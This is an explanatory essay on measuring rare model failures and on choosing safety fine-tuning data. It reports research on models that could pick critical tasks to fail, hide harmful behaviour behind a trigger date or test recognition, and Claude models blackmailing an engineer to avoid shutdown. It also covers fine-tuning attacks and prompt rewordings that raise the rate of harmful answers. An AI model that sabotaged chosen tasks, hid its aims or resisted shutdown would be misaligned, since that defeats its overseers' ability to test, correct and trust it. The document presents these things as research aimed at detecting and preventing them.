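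Suppose 1% of inputs are of a rare kind with a loss of 1, and all the others have a loss of 0.01. The average loss is 0.0199. Ordinary sampling takes about 2,450 samples to bring the standard error down to 10% of that average. If half the samples are of the rare kind instead, the weights are 0.02 for the rare kind and 1.98 for the others. The weighted losses are 0.02 and 0.0198, so even a single sample gives nearly the average.

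A bad guess can make the estimate misleading. If the builder samples the rare kind only once in 10,000 draws, a test of 1,000 inputs misses it 90% of the time. When it does, every input in the test has the same weighted loss, about 0.0099, so the estimate is half the true value yet appears to have no sampling error.

### Weights in training

The same identity applies to the gradients used in training. Oversampling rare cases with corrective weights can reduce the noise in each step, but the model still minimises the average loss under p. Dropping the weights makes it minimise the average loss under q instead.

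For example, suppose a model can output only a single number c, and the right answer is 1 for a rare 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. Minimising the average squared error gives c = 0.01, which is wrong by 0.99 on the rare inputs. If the builder makes half the training examples rare and applies the corrective weights, c is still 0.01. Without the weights, c is 0.5, and the largest error falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the lowest possible. The average squared error on the original mix of inputs rises from about 0.01 to 0.25.

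So a builder who oversamples rare cases to lower the worst-case error should leave out the corrective weights. Christoffel sampling includes them because it is designed to keep the error under P small.

A builder can also keep the data as it is and multiply the loss on the rare cases, as in group reweighting. On average this gives the same gradient as oversampling, but with more noise. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods in machine translation, with about 56 million training sentence pairs for English–Czech and 600,000 for English–Romanian. In one setting, Romanian gets about 29% of the total weight instead of its natural 1%. Oversampling does this by putting about 29 Romanian examples in every 100. Weighting keeps about one in 100 and multiplies its loss by 27, so the gradient changes a great deal depending on whether a batch contains no Romanian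 examples or two.

In their measurements, the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with oversampling. Oversampling always converged faster, though both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. However, when Li and colleagues paired Romanian with French, heavy oversampling made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French.

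To fix this, they heavily oversampled the languages with little data in the first half of training, then returned to natural proportions in the second. Compared with using natural proportions throughout, this raised scores on those languages by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and lowered scores on the languages with the most data by 0.2.

### Whether weights change what a large network learns

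In the example with a single number c, the weights mattered because the model had to be wrong somewhere. A large network may be able to fit every training example, in which case there is no trade-off between errors for the weights to affect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, for most weightings, the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

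The usual classification loss explains why the effect fades. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a margin m, the loss on that example is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by 256 is equivalent to reducing m by ln 256, or about 5.5. Training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging all the margins, and a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less as they grow. For linear models, theorists had already proved that the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed this explanation for deep networks.

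Penalising large network weights (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect of importance weighting, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small replication from 2025, also found that the effect of importance weighting faded as training went on.

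Byrd and Lipton suggest that the final network may depend only on the locations of the training examples, not their density. If so, the fill distance would matter more than the number of copies. In a network trained until it fits all its training data, repeating a rare example 50 times would achieve little, while 50 different examples from the same region could move the decision boundary.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which weights fail. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier failures all involved losses with exponential tails. With a loss that falls like 1/m, where m is the margin, multiplying the loss by 4 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, however large the margin becomes. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only the network's last layer is retrained and the model is too small to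 fit every example, so the weights still affect the result.

Stopping early is another option, as Sagawa and colleagues found with group DRO. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two kinds of handwritten digit with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With a re-weighted loss, it had learned all the distinctions about equally well by step 70.

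They explain this with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a measure of its strength in the training labels. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the distinctions among them are √R times as strong, and the network learns them √R times faster. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes the learning times equal. The simplified model ends in the same state with or without weights.

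In language-model pretraining, unlike in these experiments, the loss on the training text stays well above zero. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics. They changed only the order of the data or the weights on the loss, and tested general knowledge with MMLU and mathematical word problems with GSM8K.

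| Use of the same data | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| Mixed, equal loss weights | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Mixed, mathematics loss counted twice | 32.3 | 38.6 |
| Mixed, weights set automatically | 32.2 | 39.8 |

Counting the mathematics loss twice raised the GSM8K score by 11 points without adding any mathematics data. Each result comes from a single run, so the small gain on MMLU could be chance. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens, which also included code, automatic weights raised GSM8K by 17 points and improved all four other benchmarks. The order of the data mattered even more than the weights, and a model that learned mathematics first had lost nearly all of it by the end of training.

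The automatic rule makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss, so high-loss domains get less weight, whereas Group DRO gives them more. Li and colleagues want to stop noisy gradients in high-loss domains from dominating training, and they measure success by benchmark averages. Their results show that weights can change what a language model learns, but this rule is unsuitable for a builder who wants to lower the highest loss.

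Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore still matter in a short fine-tuning run, although they would probably have little effect if it continued for long enough.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

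Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent test. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand tests without a failure give a bound of 0.0003.

Estimating the probability takes more tests than bounding it. The relative standard error of the observed failure rate is

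$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

If the failure probability p is 0.0001, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million tests under plain sampling. Those tests would contain about 100 failures, and the precision depends on the number of failures. If a person also has to judge each output, plain sampling soon becomes unaffordable.

### Sampling from a related model that fails more often

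Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests if the tester can make failures more common. Angell and colleagues use it to test language models whose answers are randomly sampled. They first showed that a single answer is a poor measure of the risk. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had another model judge the answers. The table compares one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

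| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One importance sampling method estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt by sampling answers from a related model that fails more often. It weights each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the related model. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include a failure only about 5% of the time.

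The two models have to be similar. If each token in a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the related model, the weight for the whole answer is 1.05^(−200), or about 0.00006. Making failures more common in the related model makes it less similar to the original, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. If the related model almost never fails in some way that the original does, the estimate will usually miss that kind of failure, as with the undersampled rare inputs in the earlier example.

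Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 answers per prompt from the original model. The results generally matched, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and importance sampling had the greatest advantage for the rarest failures.

This check is least informative for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. When the true probability of failure is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 answers contain no failures, and the comparison leaves out prompts with none. Even with ten failures in 10,000 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some of the reported estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

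Errors by the judge also matter more when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of 0.0001 will look like 0.0011. A judge that misses a kind of harm altogether makes the estimate too low, and more samples will not correct it. The method requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before responding.

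The same research shows how much a small change in the prompt can matter. Another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 0.28. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests supported the general pattern. With 100 attempts per request, 11% of the original requests led to at least one harmful answer from that model, compared with 61% when the researchers used the worst rewording of each.

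The right response is the same for both wordings, but the model's output changes sharply between them. In Climaco and Garcke's bound, this corresponds to a large λ_m, so a training example at one wording gives little assurance about the other.

Estimates for many prompts can help to predict the worst one that will arrive later. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

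$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of prompts have a failure probability above 0.1, there is a 95% chance that 300 new prompts will include at least one of them. The researchers tested such predictions by randomly dividing 7,725 reworded prompts into two sets, and the predictions were accurate. However, a random division probably puts different wordings of the same request in both sets, so the second set would resemble the first much more than new users' prompts would.

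### Measuring rare failures without access to the model's weights

Testers who can only send prompts and read the responses can instead split a rare event into a chain of commoner ones. A response of 20,000 tokens may be too rare to sample directly, but responses of 900 tokens are less rare, and some of the prompts that cause them are close to prompts that cause longer ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and F is the failure itself, then

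$$P(F)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F\mid F_{m-1}).$$

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It varies those prompts at random, rejecting any change that makes the response too short, until there are 1,000 again. Each round takes 900 new queries and reaches responses one-tenth as likely as those in the round before.

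With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the length thresholds in successive rounds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.000335. This took 3,700 queries, which would have produced about one such response with plain sampling. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 0.013 from 1,900 queries.

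Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models, measuring both very long responses and endless repetition. When a failure was common, 200 queries were enough. In each of four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. They did not check accuracy for much rarer failures and make no claim about it.

The estimates depend heavily on the prompts, which are random strings of tokens that the researchers generate using a small language model's vocabulary and embeddings. Different small models give different strings. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of a very long response was 0.545 with one set of prompts and 0.0093 with another. The researchers describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not failure rates to expect in deployment. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which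 indicates how little they resemble ordinary requests.

The method also needs failures that come in degrees. Response length can range from mild cases to severe ones, but if a model behaves perfectly until it encounters a particular password, its behavior doesn't show whether a prompt is getting closer to triggering the failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) develops another method based on repeatedly resampling a weighted set of samples.

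The search also collects prompts that cause the failure, and Eshra and colleagues suggest using them in further training. A builder who does this should then estimate the probability again with a new search, because good results on the collected prompts may only mean that the model has learned those prompts.

### Shifts in use and failures placed on purpose

A measured failure rate applies to the input distribution used in the test. If no input is more than M times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of M. This follows from the importance-sampling identity, because no weight exceeds M. For M = 1,000, a rate of one in a million could rise to one in a thousand. The bound gives no protection against an attacker who keeps repeating one failing input.

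UK AISI is concerned that a capable model might choose where it fails, which would matter even if the overall failure rate were low. Suppose a model handles a million tasks a day, 100 of them critical, and fails on 0.01% of all tasks, or 100 a day. If the failures fall at random, a critical task fails about once every 100 days. If the model chooses where to fail, all 100 critical tasks can fail every day with the same overall failure rate. A random sample of tasks would be very unlikely to reveal the difference.

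This argument applies only to a model that has an aim its developers did not intend and can recognise which tasks are critical. It is a reason not to rely on such a model's average failure rate, but it is not evidence that current models behave this way. UK AISI mentions the simple safeguard of averaging over many outputs so that no single one decides the result, but adds that high-stakes uses need more robust approaches.

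The chance of catching a model's harmful actions in training also depends on how often it takes them. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model typically spends far more time in deployment than in training, so harmful actions too rare to appear in training can still occur in deployment.

### Estimating tail risk without finding a failing input

The methods above all need to produce some failures, from either the model or a related one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that this may be impossible for the most serious failures. Adversarial training removes only the failures that testers find. Users may try inputs that no tester considered, attackers may search more extensively than the developer did, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave well until the test ends.

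In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a model that internally checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until it is. Testers could change the dates in a set of news articles, but the model might detect that other details do not fit. Hilton suggests that they randomise the details they cannot get right, such as the name of the president. Perhaps only one combination in a trillion would pass the model's check, which is too rare to find by sampling. An algorithm that examined the model's internal calculations might still find that the harmful behaviour is triggered when three particular units are active together.

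ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once. If each is strongly active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could measure such a small probability by sampling, but a developer could calculate it from the features' individual probabilities. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimate without ever having seen a failure.

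The estimate would be useful even if it were only accurate enough to distinguish a model that hides harmful aims from a harmless one. A model that hides harmful aims may recognise tests almost perfectly, but it will probably make a mistake occasionally. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour on a broad range of inputs should then be much higher than the harmless model's, even if both are tiny.

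This calculation could fail in several ways. It needs a detector for catastrophic actions, and a model could exploit actions the detector misses. The model might also have information about a future opportunity that the testers' distribution does not include. Assuming that parts of the network are independent can also give badly wrong answers. ARC describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, recomputes it in the next, and outputs 1 if the two results match. The output is always 1, but a method that assumes the two results are independent would estimate the probability of a 1 as one half.

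Computing such probabilities accurately is also intractable in general. ARC hopes that training leaves evidence of how a harmful behaviour arose, and that an estimator given this evidence could use at least as much information as the training process did.

So far, the experiments favour ordinary importance sampling. Hilton and a colleague tested transformers with one, two and four layers. Their "catastrophe" was an arbitrary output token whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and they used a billion runs to find the true probability. The best method based on the model's internal calculations beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

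The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to theory, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the current state of that work. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture there is a way to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The algorithm estimates the network's average output, which is easier than estimating the probability of a rare failure.

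Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random. ARC plans to record the structure as it forms during training, since it may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. It has not yet fully understood any non-trivial example, and has spent little time on realistic input distributions or on how to define the behaviour that training should reward. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, does not yet have a precise mathematical conjecture. Anyone measuring a rare failure today has to use sampling, with importance weights or a chain of intermediate events where those apply.

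## Which examples made safety fine-tuning hold up in experiments

When a company fine-tunes a chat model on its own harmless data, the model often answers more harmful requests. A common remedy is to mix in a few safety examples, most of them harmful requests paired with refusals. Researchers have recently compared several ways of choosing these examples, and in most comparisons the number of examples and the quality of the pool they came from mattered at least as much as the selection rule. Nearly all the results are averages over a benchmark, so they are little help in judging how a model handles the worst input, or even the worst category of harm.

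### Refusals from every category of harm

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. A classifier sorted the pool into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of safe requests, and ordinary answers to safe requests. In a preliminary test that added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most.

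They then compared random choice with three rules that spread the examples over categories of harm:

- The balanced rule uses a language model to label each example with its harm categories, then draws equally from each category at random.
- The central rule uses the same labels, averages the embeddings in each category, and takes the examples closest to that average.
- The reference rule needs no labels for the pool. It measures each example's average similarity to labelled examples from another dataset, assigns it to the most similar category, and takes the highest-scoring examples in each.

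Each rule also has a version limited to refusals of harmful requests. Another model scored answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 without any safety examples.

| Selection rule | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
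| Balanced, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Central, refusals only | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Reference, refusals only | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

According to the abstract, adding 0.05% more data reduced harmful output by up to 41%. The 41% matches the result for the reference rule with 100 refusals, which lowered the score from 2.37 to 1.39. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, and the smallest set tested was 0.25%, so the 0.05% is probably a mistake. The 41% comes from a single run, and the same rule did worse with 150 examples than with 100.

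The refusals-only version of the balanced rule has better support, because Pham and colleagues repeated the test with different random draws. It clearly beat random choice at 100 and 150 examples. In tests on four other models with 50 or 100 examples, it beat random choice in all eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.23 points.

Pham and colleagues conclude that diversity across categories is crucial, but the evidence for diversity alone is weak. When examples aren't restricted to refusals, the balanced rule's confidence intervals overlap those of random choice at every size. Random choice may already be diverse enough, since 150 random examples include about three from a category that makes up 2% of the pool.

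Adding examples helped more than choosing them well. Going from 100 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.89, about twice the largest reduction that any selection rule achieved with 100 examples. Selection is therefore most useful when someone has to write or check every example, or when more safety data would make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

With refusals only, the central rule beat random choice up to 250 examples, but it was no better at 500 and slightly worse at 350 and 1,000. Hacohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classification, where typical examples helped most when the budget was small. A rule that keeps picking from the middle of each category eventually adds near-duplicates and leaves the edges uncovered.

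### Examples the model currently gets wrong

A safety example may teach a model little if the model already refuses the request. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DataRx* by dividing harmful prompts into those a model refused and those it answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the model on one set or the other. For all three models they tried, training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely led to fewer harmful answers than training on those it had refused.

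Their method, DataRx, replaces this division with a continuous score:

1. Run 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 with compliant answers through the model, and average its internal representations for each set at every layer.
2. Score any request–answer pair d by how much closer its representation is to the refusal average than to the compliance average:

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_l(d),\,C_l^{\text{refuse}}\big)-\cos\big(h_l(d),\,C_l^{\text{comply}}\big)\Big].$$

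3. For each candidate, compute this score for the dataset's safe answer and for the model's own answer to the same request.
4. Rank the candidates by the difference between the two scores, and keep those with the largest.

L is the number of layers, h_l(d) is the representation at layer l, and the two C's are the averages from the first step. For a question about defacing a national monument, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24. For a question about robbing a museum, the model already refused, and the gap was −0.02.

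Unlike the uncertainty scores used in active learning, this score depends on the model's answers, so it can find confident mistakes. However, it requires a safe answer for every candidate in advance, so it can reduce the number of training examples but not the work of writing safe answers.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation, with one safety example per 100 task examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three benchmarks and the seven tasks. "Balanced refusals" is the rule from Pham and colleagues.

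| Safety pool | Model | No safety data | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| BeaverTails | Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| Aegis | Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Aegis | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Aegis | Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 32.9 | 30.0 |

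The paper emphasises the fall from 59.2% to 13.7% for Llama 3. That comparison is with random examples from BeaverTails, which made the model much less safe than no safety data at all. Compared with no safety data, the fall is from 20.2% to 13.7%. (Another table in the paper gives 17.2% for what appears to be the same DataRx setting.)

Some BeaverTails answers comply with the harmful request, so a random sample partly trains the model to do the same. DataRx selects only from refusals, which explains some of its advantage over random selection. The balanced rule also selects only from refusals and reached 27.9% on Llama 3, so DataRx's ranking probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement.

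Changing the pool of safety examples had a larger effect than changing the rule for selecting from it. With random selection, replacing BeaverTails with Aegis lowered Llama 3's rate from 59.2% to 7.5%, while the best selection rule within Aegis lowered it by another three percentage points. Even balanced refusals from BeaverTails left Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe than fine-tuning without safety data, so a rule that works with one pool can fail with another.

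DataRx also has no rule against repetition. Two of the top-ranked examples in the paper contain the same question about the monument, and one of them pairs it with a refusal about insulting someone. Someone choosing only 100 examples would want to remove such duplicates and check that each refusal fits its request.

Safety depends on the learning rate as well as the choice of data. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the models much less safe on most tasks, though it usually improved task accuracy. If slightly lower accuracy is acceptable, a lower learning rate may prevent part of the damage without any safety data.

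### Weights learned against a simulated attack

A customer who fine-tunes a model may include harmful examples, deliberately or by accident. The developer then has to choose safety data in advance that will still work after this training. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, learn a weight for each safety example by simulating the attack. They begin with a model briefly trained on the whole safety pool, and then repeat these steps:

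1. Take a training step on a batch of safety examples, counting each according to its current weight.
2. Take a further step on harmful examples, as an attack would.
3. Measure the loss on separate safety examples.
4. Change the weights to reduce that loss, and reset the model.

If w holds the weights, θ(w) is the model after the first step, and α is the size of the simulated attack, the objective is

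$$\min_w\ L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta(w)-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta(w))\big).$$

The method selects the examples with the highest weights. Finding the weights exactly would require training the model to completion after every change to them, so the method trains for a single step instead and also approximates the gradient.

In the main test, Liu and colleagues used each rule to select 5,000 of 11,604 safety examples from BeaverTails, or 2,500 of 5,018 from a second pool, RepNoise-Refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B on the selected data, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 other examples. Most of these were mathematics problems, and between 0% and 30% of the 1,000 were harmful. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts, averaged over five attack strengths.

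| Safety data | BeaverTails | RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 62.1 | 25.9 |
| Random selection | 65.1 | 29.5 |
| Least similar to the customer's data | 76.7 | 29.3 |
| Pharmacist | 61.6 | 25.9 |

Pharmacist beat random selection by about 3.5 points, but any advantage over training on the full pool could be due to chance. With Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, training on the full pool produced slightly safer models. As with DataRx, the choice of pool mattered far more than the rule for selecting examples from it.

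On BeaverTails, picking the examples least similar to the customer's data worked much worse than picking at random. Distance alone does not distinguish an unusual harm from a badly labelled or irrelevant example. Farthest point sampling has the same weakness.

The defence holds up badly against the strongest attack, which an average over attack strengths hides. When Pharmacist selected the examples from the RepNoise-Refusal pool, 2.2% of answers were unsafe after harmless fine-tuning, but 53.4% were unsafe when 30% of the customer's data was harmful. With randomly selected examples, 56.6% were unsafe under the same attack. Anyone who expects determined attackers would need another defence, whichever examples they chose.

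Training on the selected examples took 1.3 hours instead of 3.0, but selecting them took 3.9 hours, so the method saves time overall only if the same set is used for at least three training runs. Liu and colleagues suggest reusing the set for other models, but they did not test this in their comparison of models, where they ran the selection separately for each one.

### Removing risky tokens from the customer's data

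Instead of adding safety examples, a developer can remove the parts of the customer's data that weaken refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, do this one token at a time. Their method, TOSS, fine-tunes one reference model on harmful answers and another on useful ones. For each token in the customer's answers, it compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

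$$S(\text{token})=\log P_{\text{harmful}}(\text{token})-\log P_{\text{useful}}(\text{token}).$$

A token with probability 0.30 under the harmful model and 0.02 under the useful one scores log 15, or about 2.7. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and ignores the top 10% when computing the training loss. The model still receives those tokens as context but does not learn to produce them. An extended version, TOSS-Pro, adds the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful model's training data, retrains that model, and scores the tokens again.

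The researchers had noticed that fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer most, often replacing the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant reply. Ignoring the first five tokens of every answer made the model safer but less useful. Risky tokens also occur later in answers, and a fixed rule like this misses them.

They tested the method on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. With Llama 3 8B, the win rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in 11 categories, were:

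| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Add safety examples | 64.6% |
| Drop 10% of tokens at random | 65.0% |
| Drop whole examples (SEAL) | 68.8% |
| TOSS | 87.5% |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% |

TOSS also had a win rate of 68.4% on ordinary requests, so it became safer without becoming less useful. Adding safety examples worked no better than dropping random tokens, perhaps because a few refusals could not offset 22,000 harmful answers.

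These win rates compare each model with one trained on data that was about 20% harmful, so a model could win regularly and still be unsafe. The result supports cleaning the data before adding refusals to it, but a developer would still need to measure how often the trained model gives harmful answers.

### Averages and the worst task

Zhang and colleagues report results for each of the seven fine-tuning tasks. The next table gives, in per cent, the highest rate of unsafe answers across them for the same models and rules as before.

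| Safety pool | Model | No safety data | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B | 31.0 | 79.2 | 46.0 | 22.7 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | 80.8 | 29.6 | 16.1 |
| BeaverTails | Mistral 7B | 90.3 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Aegis | Llama 3 8B | 31.0 | 21.8 | 23.1 | 15.0 |
| Aegis | Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| Aegis | Mistral 7B | 90.3 | 80.7 | 74.0 | 68.3 |

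DataRx has the lowest worst-task rate in every row, but some of those rates are still very high. With Aegis, Mistral's rate was about 16% after five of the tasks, 63% after translation and 68% after programming, for an average of 30.0%. A rule with a lower average can also have a higher worst-task rate. On Llama 3 with Aegis, balanced refusals had a lower average than random selection (6.0% against 7.5%) but a slightly higher worst-task rate (23.1% against 21.8%).

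These are maximums over fine-tuning tasks, but each figure is an average over many harmful prompts, so the result for a single category of harm could be much worse. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, 150 balanced refusals brought the average score down to 1.19. If the 14 categories in that test are equally common, one could have the maximum score of 4 while the others average 0.97.

To test whether safety examples protect against harms they do not cover, an experimenter could leave one category of harm out of training and then test the model on it. The same design works for languages and styles of phrasing. The main comparisons of selection rules do not include such tests. Their test prompts often come from different datasets than the training examples, but they cover many of the same harms. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary changes of wording greatly raised the chance of a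 harmful answer to some requests, which is a reason for caution about how far the protection extends.

### Training that carries over to different situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a larger change of situation. Earlier Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

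| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that resist the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss the ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got answers that discussed the ethics by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions during generation, then removed the instructions before training. The actions were acceptable in both versions of the data, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from how the answers explained those actions.

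In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself has to act, using tools. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like data. The two datasets differed in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best and training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out measures.

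The quality of the answers made a large difference. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

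OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports weaker results for a similar idea. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents that describe AI systems choosing the right action and give the systems' reasons. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that misbehave, and a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

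On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on good behaviour did about as well as the one trained on bad behaviour. On the other two, it did better on blackmail, which agrees with Anthropic's result, but worse on concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. Measuring only blackmail would not have shown how little the effect extended to other behaviour.

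The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement. Anthropic used documents about a specific character and constitution, then did some training on harmless conduct. OpenAI used one existing collection of fictional scenarios and deliberately left out safety training.

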